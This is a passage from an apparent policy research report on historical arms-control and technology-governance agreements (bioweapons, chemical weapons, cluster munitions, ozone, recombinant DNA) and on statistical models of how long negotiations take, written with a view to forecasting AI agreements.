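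Western governments had reason to suspect that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. But the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Proof came in October 1989, fourteen and a half years after the treaty took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet biological weapons laboratory, defected to Britain.

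Exposing the programme did not settle the matter. Leitenberg writes that American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who ran it in their posts. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to visitors, then dragged out the talks on arranging the visits until they ended in 1996. Three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. Efforts at the civilian sites went better, because Western money for converting them to peaceful work also bought access.

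Each side mistrusted the other. After November 1969, American agencies used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the US biological weapons programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that this did not affect the Soviet decision to cheat. But *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, says the campaign may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, a belief inspectors could have tested.

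Members of the BWC later tried to add inspections. Formal talks on a verification protocol began in 1995. In July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries endorsed the chairman's draft as the basis for a final decision, according to *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims). The US ambassador, Donald Mahley, then rejected it. By his count, the negotiations had taken 23 sessions over about six and a half years (International Information Programs, *Statement by the United States to the Ad Hoc Group*, 2001).

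Mahley said that Washington could not support the text even with changes. According to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, he argued that visits could expose American companies' trade secrets and the country's biodefence work, yet would have almost no chance of finding a hidden programme elsewhere. The second objection is serious because a small biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, and a cheat would not declare it.

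People close to the talks disagree about whether the United States stopped a deal that was about to succeed. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, wrote that his administration would have embraced the protocol. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached an impasse anyway, because some of the participating states had wanted all along to weaken the convention.

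The effort resumed in another form in 2022, when the members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group works by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In August 2026 the chairman reported that delegates had agreed 90.6% of the draft report, but every agreed paragraph lapses if they cannot agree on the whole. The draft's two new mechanisms cover scientific advice and technical assistance, not inspection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes controls on the transfer of materials and technology as still deeply contested. The last scheduled session opens on 7 December 2026.

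This history is awkward to enter in a data set. A forecaster could reasonably record it either as one failure after six and a half years and a new effort still open after four, or as a single effort to verify the ban, unfinished after 31 years.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 member states, according to UNODA's *About the Biological Weapons Convention*. CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many commentators had feared. It is hard to say how much it contributed, because germs are also unreliable weapons that can infect the side that releases them. The ban was signed about three years after talks began, but more than half a century later there is still no system for verifying it.

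### Chemical weapons: the slower route with inspectors

Britain separated the issue of biological weapons from that of chemical weapons in 1968, which set up something close to a natural experiment. The same governments negotiated a biological ban without inspectors and a chemical ban with them, mostly in the same conference in Geneva. They signed the biological treaty in 1972. A working group on chemical weapons began only in 1980, the text was ready in 1992, and governments signed it in January 1993, almost 21 years after the biological treaty.

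Inspection explains only part of the gap. Armies had used gas on a large scale and still held tens of thousands of tons of it, while the United States had already given up its biological weapons. The Soviet government resisted all intrusive inspections until the later 1980s, and accepted them for chemical weapons in 1987, the year of the INF Treaty. Cold War tensions therefore caused much of the delay.

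The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stronger than the Biological Weapons Convention. According to Wasil and colleagues, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out routine inspections and supervises the destruction of stocks. If one member demands an inspection of another, the OPCW can send a team at twelve hours' notice, and the inspected government has no right to refuse. By July 2023 the members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared.

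Inspectors can detect a violation but cannot force a government to stop. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons, yet the other members did not suspend its rights until April 2021. Russia, which is itself suspected of using chemical weapons, protected Syria with its vetoes in the UN Security Council. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the nerve agent used in England in 2018 and the suspected poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

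Wasil and colleagues compared the OPCW and the BWC with the IAEA, the START treaties and the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate their export controls. They examined each one's purpose, powers and governance, and what happened when a member broke the rules. They concluded that verification is essential. Their evidence supports this for the period after signature, but it is a poor guide to how long a verified treaty takes to obtain, because they studied only arrangements that governments did conclude.

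### Cluster munitions and the Oslo Process

A cluster munition is a container that scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs. Many fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. Governments had worried about cluster munitions since the 1960s. The natural place to act was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, but its members decide by consensus, so any member that used the weapon could block a ban. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used cluster munitions heavily in southern Lebanon, the CCW's members again failed to agree even to start negotiations. On the last day of their meeting, Norway announced that it would hold its own talks.

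Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, pick out four ways in which this Oslo Process differed from the CCW:

- The participants agreed on the goal before they negotiated. In February 2007, 46 states promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".
- They set a deadline, the end of 2008.
- The rules allowed votes, so no single government had a veto.
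- Campaigners and survivors took part alongside diplomats.

The wording of the goal left open which munitions caused unacceptable harm, so Britain, France and Germany, which had cluster munitions, could sign up without conceding that theirs were among them. By the time the argument over the definition had to be settled, they had already promised a treaty. Governments that rejected the goal could not easily join later to obstruct it. The final conference, in Dublin, admitted as full participants only states that had endorsed a declaration agreed in Wellington in February 2008, according to the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2012).

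Campaigners supplied evidence as well as pressure. Some governments wanted an exemption for bomblets that destroy themselves if they fail to explode on impact. At the Vienna meeting in December 2007, a Norwegian charity, Norway's defence research institute and a British bomb disposal expert presented a study of one such model, the M85, based on tests and on what surveyors had found in Lebanon. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, recalls that the study made a strong impression on delegates because it showed that the safety feature did not make the weapon acceptable. The chairs also kept control of the draft treaty by revising it themselves after each meeting, instead of following the usual practice of letting every delegation put brackets around whatever it disliked.

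In Dublin, 107 states adopted the convention by acclamation on 30 May 2008, eighteen months after Norway's announcement. Nobody needed to force a vote, though the possibility of one probably discouraged states from holding out. Ninety-four states signed in December 2008, and the treaty took effect in August 2010. Meanwhile, the CCW opened its own talks on the same weapon, but they ended without agreement in 2011. So the nature of the weapon cannot explain why one set of talks succeeded quickly and the other failed.

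The Oslo process gave up the participation of the largest military powers. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan all stayed out. The United States still influenced the outcome through its allies, who secured a clause that lets members fight alongside countries that have not joined. Russia and Ukraine, neither of them members, have both used cluster munitions in their war, and between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of them to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions states should uphold ban treaty* (2025). In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) records 1,063 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in 2025, 87% of them civilians.

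The states that joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions have mostly done what they promised. According to a fact sheet from the convention's secretariat (2026), all 41 members that declared stockpiles have destroyed them, eliminating 1.5 million munitions that contained 178.5 million bomblets. These figures come from the members themselves, and only 60% filed their annual report in 2025. Wan and colleagues call this level of oversight "demonstrated compliance" and compare it to pupils checking their own homework. It is still more than many treaties offer, since nearly 40% of the 128 arms control agreements they examined had no oversight.

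They also argue that the treaty has damaged the reputation of countries that use the weapon. That may be true, but it has not stopped governments from using the weapon in the wars where they most wanted to. The two years of the Oslo Process are a fair estimate of how long willing governments need to bind themselves, but not of how long it takes to bind the main producers, who remain outside the treaty after eighteen years.

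### Ozone: a small first step that governments could tighten

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they are stable and don't burn. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published an argument that this stability was a danger. CFCs survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation, in two steps:

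Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a small amount of chlorine destroys a great deal of ozone.

In 1974 this was a prediction, and nobody had measured any loss. The United States still banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978, which was fairly easy because manufacturers already had other propellants. Sweden, Norway and Canada took similar steps. Most of Europe did little, and Britain above all dismissed the problem as greatly exaggerated, according to an account by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. American interest also faded once the most visible use was gone. World CFC production fell for some years and then began to rise again.

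Formal talks opened in January 1982 and led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, in which governments promised to cooperate on research but accepted no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, a loss that no model had predicted. Negotiations on limits began in December 1986 and produced the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Governments signed it before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the Antarctic hole.

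The Montreal Protocol at first covered only five CFCs and three related chemicals called halons. It required rich countries to halve their use of those CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. Two of its provisions became important later. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which gave those countries a reason to join. Members could also tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a decision that bound them all, without a new round of ratification.

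The members of the Montreal Protocol quickly used their power to tighten its limits on CFCs. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it. In 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996. Developing countries completed their phase-out in 2010. Many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to reduce those too.

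Sunstein attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to American self-interest. The US government had compared the cost of replacing CFCs with the harm CFCs would do to Americans, chiefly through skin cancer. It found that cuts would be worthwhile even if no other country made any, so it did not need to trust its rivals. By the same calculation, the cuts in greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol were not worthwhile for the United States, and it opposed the agreement.

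Industry's position changed as well. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits and said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if they would be profitable. Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of the expected agreement, and a forecaster who considers only the substitutes that exist before talks begin may be too pessimistic.

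The Montreal Protocol has no inspectorate, but anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11 emissions had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. The violation had gone on for about six years before anyone published evidence of it, compared with more than twice as long for the Soviet germ programme, which left no such trace in the air.

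Countries signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the 1974 paper on CFCs. Rich countries ended most production 21 years after the paper, and poor countries did so after 35. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition around 2066, about 92 years after the paper. When a technology's damage outlasts its use, the date the technology comes under control is very different from the date the danger ends.

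### Recombinant DNA: a pause with an end in sight

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague called in 1971 to object, and Berg put off the experiment. In June 1973 scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy asked Berg to do it.

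Berg and ten colleagues replied with a letter, published in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. Nobody could enforce the pause, but biologists appear to have kept to it, at least in their public work.

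About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They recommended an end to the pause, with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment. The riskier the work, the more secure the laboratory would have to be, and the more the experimenter would have to rely on bacteria too weak to survive outside it. The delegates thought a few experiments were still too dangerous to do at all. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which left them with a technical question they could answer in four days.

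The pause lasted seven months. NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar, with four levels of laboratory security. They were binding only as a condition of funding, so private companies could ignore them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months, then allowed it to continue under local rules. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none.

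Specialists who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be turned into an epidemic germ by accident. Experiments with viral DNA supported this conclusion, and no one had fallen ill. NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, and within a few years most experiments needed little or no prior approval. Whether this counts as decay depends on why it happened. If the early rules were stricter than the danger warranted, relaxing them was a correction, and an analyst would be wrong to code it as a loss of control.

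Thorsteinson, who doubts that a voluntary pause would work for AI, points out that molecular biology in 1975 was a small field, mostly in the United States, and that its members expected to resume work after the conference. Both points help explain the speed. A few hundred people who largely knew each other and depended on a handful of funders paused certain experiments for a few months.

The pause also did not bind the people whose work was most dangerous. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar while their country's secret weapons programme was adopting the same techniques. The three years from alarm to guidelines therefore measure how quickly scientists working openly brought the risk of accidents under control, and exclude deliberate misuse.

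### Moratoria that end and restraint that lasts

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, broadly divides moratoria on technologies into those that are soon lifted and those that become indefinite bans. His examples of the first type are the recombinant DNA pause, the 2014 US halt to work that makes viruses more dangerous, and a partial restriction on consumer genetic tests in 2013. For the second, he cites the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, which he links to the 1963 test ban treaty, and the bans on human cloning and on heritable changes to human genes. He also cites Germany, which suspended some of its nuclear reactors for three months after the 2011 Fukushima accident and eventually closed all its reactors.

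Only one case in the table began with a moratorium. It fits the first type, except that the scientists replaced their pause with rules, and it was the rules that faded over the following years. Some of Barnett's other cases also fit less neatly than they first seem to. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear testing collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed, almost two years before the test-ban treaty. The halt to the virus work ended after more than three years, and in 2025 the US government imposed a new one.

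His list also leaves out moratoria that never began. Thorsteinson notes that AI companies ignored a 2023 public call for a six-month pause. An estimate of how often such calls succeed should include these cases, though an estimate of how long pauses last can omit them.

Jeffrey Heninger has collected cases in which societies chose not to pursue a technology and kept to that choice for decades under ordinary institutions. His main example is American nuclear power, where no reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. In Heninger's account, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense. Congress never banned reactors. He also lists research on artificially cooling the planet, trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines, and the genetic modification of humans. Most of his evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years.

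Barnett thinks a halt to AI lasting more than a few decades would probably need a worldwide police state, because the reward for breaking it would be so large. Heninger replies that people in 1978 might have expected some catastrophe if told that American reactor building was about to stop for 45 years, and that none occurred. His examples show that a society can forgo a valuable technology without tyranny. They are weaker evidence about rivalry between countries, since others went on building reactors and America lost little security by stopping.

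Heninger also counts biological weapons as a case of restraint, while acknowledging that the Soviet Union cheated. More than 50 years after the treaty, no government openly has a programme. Yet the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, ran the largest programme in history for at least the first 17 years. The taboo lasted because governments publicly claimed to comply, whether or not they did.

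Nuclear power also raises a measurement problem, because it has no signature, entry into force or agreed goal. Its 45 years therefore belong only in the last column of the table, since they measure how long restraint lasted, not how long it took to arrange. Regulation only partly explains that restraint, because demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected and high interest rates made large plants expensive to build.

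### What went with speed

Some technologies were easier to control because few organizations made or funded them. One company made a quarter of the world's CFCs, and one agency paid for much of the early work on recombinant DNA, so a small number of decisions had a large effect. The military analyst Paul Scharre likewise finds that bans are easier when few countries have to take part. The Oslo Process banned cluster munitions quickly, even though dozens of countries had stockpiles, because it could go ahead without the countries that had the largest ones.

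Control also came faster where people could easily give up the dangerous technology. Spray can manufacturers could use other propellants, biologists could continue their work with weakened bacteria, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Scharre similarly considers military usefulness decisive, since no government wants to give up a weapon that might win a war.

The quick cases all had narrow aims. Berg's letter covered two kinds of experiment, the first version of the Montreal Protocol covered eight chemicals, and the BWC became possible when Britain separated biological weapons from chemical ones. The risk of starting with a narrow aim is that governments never go further. Members of the Montreal Protocol had a simple procedure for extending it and used it within three years, while members of the BWC had to find consensus for anything new and have been trying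 since the 1990s.

Easy detection did more for compliance than for speed. Governments had no means of detecting violations of the biological weapons treaty, but they concluded it quickly by leaving out inspections. The chemical weapons treaty needed inspectors and took the longest. Ozone was the only case in which governments got both a fast agreement and a good chance of catching cheats, because the evidence was in the air that everyone shares. Scharre maintains that inspections are not always necessary so long as countries can see whether others comply, and he places the biological weapons ban among the more successful ones. Wasil and colleagues treat the same ban as a warning. Each view is right about a different degree of control, since open use of biological weapons has been extremely rare but a vast secret arsenal escaped detection.

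Six cases are too few to separate the effects of four features, particularly as every case in the table ended in a binding rule of some kind. The failed attempts within those cases help correct for this. The 1910 aviation conference, the CCW talks on cluster munitions and the 2001 protocol all failed, but governments reached some agreement on each technology at another time or in another forum. The failed and successful attempts differed in who had to consent and how much they had to accept. A forecaster who bases an estimate on the two years of the Oslo Process is also assuming that an agreement without the leading powers would be enough.

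## Statistics on how long negotiations take

Six histories are too few to show how much each feature of a negotiation adds to its length. A few hundred agreements are enough for a rough estimate, and political scientists and economists have compiled several datasets of that size. Most cover trade, because governments sign trade agreements often and announce them publicly, while treaties that control a dangerous technology are much rarer. The best statistics therefore come from trade negotiations, in which no delegation fears that inspectors will help an enemy choose its targets.

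### What the data sets measure

The collection with the widest range of subjects began with Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*. They assembled a database of 170 multilateral agreements because hardly anyone had gathered systematic facts about what happens during negotiations. For each agreement they recorded how long the talks lasted, how many states took part and who made the first proposal. Simonelli then analysed 168 agreements in the 2011 study, timing each from the first written proposal to signature. (Oliver Guest has since used these data in a forecast of an AI agreement, *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries*.)

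Simonelli found that when an international organisation such as the UN made the first proposal, negotiations took longer for security agreements but less time for agreements on other subjects. A treaty on a dangerous technology could fall into either group, since governments may treat the same laboratory as a military asset or as an environmental hazard. The result also doesn't show that the proposer caused the difference. Governments may let an international organisation propose first when they already expect a security negotiation to be hard.

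Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, measured how long it took to negotiate 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. Using newspaper and newswire reports, they found an average of 28 months between the announcement that talks would begin and the announcement of a deal. Governments often sign weeks or months after announcing a deal, because lawyers still have to turn the political bargain into a contract. The sample excludes agreements for which Moser and Rose could find no start date.

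In *Seal the Deal?*, Lechner and Wüthrich (2016) timed a larger sample of 198 trade negotiations since 1990, from the start of talks to signature. India and Sri Lanka signed in 1998 after 26 days, while Australia and South Korea signed in 2014 after 5,072 days, or just under 14 years. The average was two and a half years, but half of the negotiations finished within about 21 months.

The United States has been faster. The Peterson Institute for International Economics found that 20 American bilateral trade deals took a year and a half on average to agree (reported in World Economic Forum, 2016). Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025) lists the individual durations, which run from 4 to 38 months.

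| Sample | Agreements | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonelli | 168 multilateral agreements on several subjects | First written proposal | Signature |
| Moser and Rose | 88 regional trade agreements | Announcement that talks will begin | Announcement of a deal |
| Lechner and Wüthrich | 198 trade agreements | Start of talks | Signature |
| Apollo, from the Peterson Institute's count | 20 US bilateral trade deals | Launch of talks | Signature |

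A forecaster can't pool these figures without adjusting them. A written proposal may circulate for years before anyone agrees to negotiate over it, and Simonelli's durations can include that period, while the trade durations leave it out. If governments had ever signed the Baruch Plan, for example, Simonelli's duration for it would have started in June 1946.

### How the Cox model separates the causes of delay

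Moser and Rose wanted to know how much the number of countries at the table slows a negotiation, apart from everything else that differs between agreements. They used a model that the statistician David Cox published in 1972:

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(Σβx)

The hazard, h(t), is the rate at which negotiations that have already lasted a time t reach agreement. The baseline, h₀(t), describes how that rate rises or falls as talks go on. Each x is a measured feature, such as the number of parties, and each β is its weight, estimated from the data. The exponential of the weighted sum multiplies the baseline rate. A multiplier of 0.5 means that talks with those features reach agreement at half the baseline rate, however long they have already lasted.

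The attraction of the model is that nobody has to guess the shape of h₀(t). Whenever a negotiation ends at some age, the method looks at all the negotiations that lasted at least that long and asks how likely it was that this one would be the one to finish. The baseline is the same for all of them, so it cancels, and what remains is

exp(Σβx) for the negotiation that finished ÷ the sum of exp(Σβx) over all those still in progress at that age.

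The computer then finds the weights that make the order in which the negotiations actually finished most probable. Suppose three negotiations have lasted equally long so far, and the third has a multiplier of 0.23 relative to the other two. The chance that it finishes next is 0.23 ÷ (1 + 1 + 0.23), or about 10%.

Moser and Rose estimated a weight of −0.642 for the natural logarithm of the number of members. Going from 2 members to 20 raises that logarithm by ln 10, or 2.303, so the multiplier is exp(−0.642 × 2.303) = 0.23. This means talks among 20 countries reach agreement at about 23% of the rate of talks between two. The standard error of 0.13 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 13% to 41%, so larger groups clearly reach agreement more slowly, but how much more slowly is uncertain.

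The weight for agreements that span more than one region of the world is −0.687. Since exp(−0.687) is 0.50, countries reach these agreements at about 50% of the rate for agreements within one region, with an interval from about 33% to 77%. Having 20 countries instead of two multiplies the rate by a further 0.23, so 20 countries from several regions would agree at about 11% of the rate of two countries from the same region.

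A lower rate doesn't translate directly into a longer duration. Halving the rate doubles the average wait only if the rate is constant over time. In general, the share of talks still unfinished at any age is the baseline share raised to the power of the multiplier. Suppose that half of all negotiations between two neighbours finish within two years. The model then gives these shares for other groups:

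- Two countries from different regions: 1 − 0.5^0.50, or 29%, finish within two years.
- Twenty countries from one region: 1 − 0.5^0.23, or 15%.
- Twenty countries from several regions: 1 − 0.5^0.11, or about 8%.

The two-year baseline in this example is invented. The weights give only relative speeds, so a forecaster who wants a date needs a baseline from another source.

Moser and Rose found weaker signs that negotiations finish sooner when the countries involved are richer or more open to trade. Doubling the members' average ratio of trade to national income goes with negotiations concluding at a rate about 50% higher, and doubling their average income per head with a rate about 18% higher. The members' population, the amount they already traded with each other, and the presence of the United States or the European Union made no measurable difference. Moser and Rose left political factors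 for later research, which is a large omission for anyone interested in arms control.

They also used the results to argue that global trade talks had poor prospects. Applying the weight on membership to the 153 participants in the Doha round gives about 6% of the two-party rate, before any adjustment for regions. This calculation extends the formula well beyond ordinary regional agreements and assumes that every extra party adds the same difficulty. How much difficulty each party adds depends on the voting rules. For example, 107 states backed the ban on cluster munitions eighteen months after Norway's announcement, partly because none of them had a veto.

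The model has a built-in assumption, known as proportional hazards, that each feature multiplies the rate by the same factor in the first month of talks and in the hundredth. Moser and Rose ran two standard tests and found no sign of a problem. In the larger sample of 198 negotiations, though, the assumption failed for several features. Lechner and Wüthrich therefore used a Weibull model, which specifies the baseline as

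h(t) = (k/λ)(t/λ)^(k−1)

where λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. If k is above one, the rate of agreement rises as talks get older. If k is below one it falls, and if k equals one it is constant.

### Novel commitments and expiry dates

What the parties are trying to agree on probably matters as much as how many parties there are. Lechner and Wüthrich checked trade agreements for 152 provisions and counted, for each member country, those that were not in its earlier agreements. For democracies, each additional 10% of provisions that were new was associated with about 279 more days of negotiation. For other governments they found no significant effect. They argue that voters are unsure how unfamiliar commitments will affect them, so elected leaders bargain for exceptions. Services, investment and intellectual property caused the most delay.

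*On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* (Mölders, 2015) similarly found, in a study of 107 trade agreements, that deeper agreements took longer to negotiate and ratify. This suggests that a first treaty to control a new technology would take longer than the average trade agreement, since almost every provision would be new to almost every member. The comparison is loose because the coding measures novelty against a long history of similar agreements, which a new technology lacks.

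Governments also bargain harder over terms that will last. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* argues that states that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to hold out for better terms, which makes agreement harder to reach. Scholars had generally held that this expectation makes cooperation easier because a state that cheats has more to lose, and the paper accepts that this is true of enforcing an agreement.

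Bearce and colleagues tested this idea on the same random sample of agreements in which they found the twofold difference in bargaining time. They conclude that negotiators can include an expiry date if they need a deal soon, or leave it out and accept the delay if they want a durable agreement. The NPT's negotiators took a middle course by giving the treaty an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

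The twofold difference may overstate how much time an expiry date would save in a particular negotiation, because negotiators choose which agreements get one. They might mainly choose minor or urgent agreements that would have been quick to negotiate anyway. They may also use expiry dates for issues they could not settle permanently. In SALT I, the delegations froze launchers for only five years because they had not agreed on lasting limits for offensive missiles. They finished the freeze on the same day as a permanent treaty on missile defences, so comparing the two agreements would show no saving in time.

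Trade agreements offer some indirect support for the theory. Among the 198 negotiations, those that produced escape clauses, which let a government suspend its commitments under pressure from imports, tended to finish sooner. Strict conditions on using those clauses were associated with longer talks. Like an expiry date, an escape clause reduces the harm of agreeing to bad terms.

### The global trade rounds and an unfinished case

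The samples in the table include only agreements that governments reached. The effect of an unfinished case on an average is easier to see in the history of global trade talks, which is short enough to work through by hand.

Governments completed eight rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the last of which created the World Trade Organization (WTO). By Moser and Rose's count, the rounds took 6, 4, 7, 16, 22, 37, 74 and 91 months, in chronological order, an average of 32 months. The Doha round, the first under the WTO, opened in November 2001 and has never produced an overall agreement.

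Leaving out the Doha Round ignores the longest negotiation. Section one's cruder method for unfinished cases divides the total months of talks by the number of completed negotiations, and the result depends on what one assumes happened to the round.

| Treatment of the Doha round | Total months | Completed rounds | Months per completed round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 257 | 8 | 32 |
| Success in December 2013, when ministers agreed one part of it | 257 + 145 = 402 | 9 | 45 |
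| Unfinished, last observed in December 2015 | 257 + 169 = 426 | 8 | 53 |
| Unfinished, still open in December 2026 | 257 + 301 = 558 | 8 | 70 |

Including the unfinished Doha round raises the median only slightly, from 19 months for the eight completed rounds to a Kaplan–Meier median of 22 months for all nine. The median is 22 months because the fifth-shortest round takes the finished share past half. It is the same whether observation of Doha stops in 2015 or the round is treated as still open, because either way Doha has lasted far longer than the longest completed round. A forecaster who quotes the median will therefore seem much more optimistic than one who quotes the average from the same nine rounds. The median is a reasonable estimate of when half of such rounds finish, but it contains almost no information about how long the slow ones take.

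Which row the Doha round belongs in depends on whether the round is over, and WTO members have never agreed on that. Before ministers met in Nairobi in December 2015, the United States made clear that it would consider the round over unless the declaration explicitly reaffirmed it, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S., Other WTO Members Dispute Meaning Of Ministerial Declaration Language On Doha*. The WTO's *Spotlight* (2016) records that the ministers acknowledged members had "different views" on how to proceed. In the draft text that the Deccan Herald published, many members reaffirmed the Doha mandates and others did not, but all expressed a strong commitment to negotiating on the remaining Doha issues.

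The outcome of the WTO's Nairobi conference left room for disagreement over whether the Doha Round had ended. The Financial Times concluded that the round had finally died, as ECIPE's *The WTO Ministerial Conference in Nairobi* notes. The South Centre's *Key Substantive and Process Issues Arising from the WTO's Nairobi Ministerial Conference* (2016) gives a legal reading in which the attempt to end the round failed and its mandates continue, because members took no formal decision to end it.

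WTO members still discuss some Doha subjects. The negotiating group on agriculture met on 23 November 2026, and members are discussing further limits on fishing subsidies. But a week later the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, told members that no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive negotiations, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). She hopes for results at a ministerial conference in 2028. Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) finds no real progress in any official WTO negotiation for at least two years.

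The 70-month figure suits a forecaster who follows the legal position, and the 53-month figure suits one who thinks the round effectively stopped in Nairobi. The 53-month figure is flawed, however, because if observation stops when the negotiators give up, the round has failed. A forecaster should then count one failure in nine attempts and report the time to success separately. The 45-month figure in the table counts the Trade Facilitation Agreement, a deal on customs procedures that ministers concluded in Bali in 2013, as success. That requires less agreement than in earlier rounds, which ended with a whole package.

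### Why a constant rate fits poorly

Dividing total months by completed rounds gives a sensible average only if every round has the same chance of finishing in the next month, however long it has already run. The trade rounds did not meet this condition. The first four took 33 months in total, or about 8 months each. Since then, governments have spent 525 months in talks, counting Doha to December 2026, and completed four more rounds, or one per 131 months. The combined average of 70 months does not fit either period.

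If rounds finished at a constant rate of one completion per 70 months, a round would have about a 10% chance of finishing within seven months. The first three rounds all finished that quickly, which would have about a one in a thousand chance of happening. A round would have about a 1.3% chance of staying open for 301 months.

The Doha round's length is much less surprising given the trend, since each round from the third onwards took longer than the one before. An exponential trend through the rounds that began in 1949 and 1986 has durations doubling about every eight years. Extending it to 2001 gives the Doha round an expected length of about 27 years, which would put its conclusion in late 2028. Two data points are too few to predict a date reliably, particularly when no substantive talks are under way, but the trend is still a better guide to the next global round than an average that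 includes the tariff talks of the 1940s.

The growth in membership, from 23 participants in the first round to 153 in Doha, explains only part of the trend toward longer trade rounds. Thirty-eight countries finished the 1950 round in seven months, while the next two rounds, with 26 participants each, took 16 and 22 months. The agenda also grew. Early rounds dealt mainly with tariffs, and later ones added subsidies, services and intellectual property.

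The 20 American trade deals depart from a constant rate in the opposite way, because their durations vary too little. They took 18 months on average. At a constant rate with that average, half of them would have finished within 13 months and about six within the first six months. But the median was 18 months, and only two finished in six months or less. Negotiators need some minimum time to exchange drafts and consult industries, so the chance of agreement starts low and then rises, which corresponds to a k above one in the Weibull model.

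The 198 trade negotiations took two and a half years on average, with a median of about 21 months. A constant chance of agreement each month would give almost exactly that median, but two departures from a constant rate may be cancelling out. The median moves up towards the average if the chance of agreement rises during each negotiation, and down if some negotiations are easier than others. A forecaster therefore can't use the average and median to determine whether talks that have already lasted three years are more or less likely to finish within the next year than they were at the outset.

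### Talks that produce no agreement

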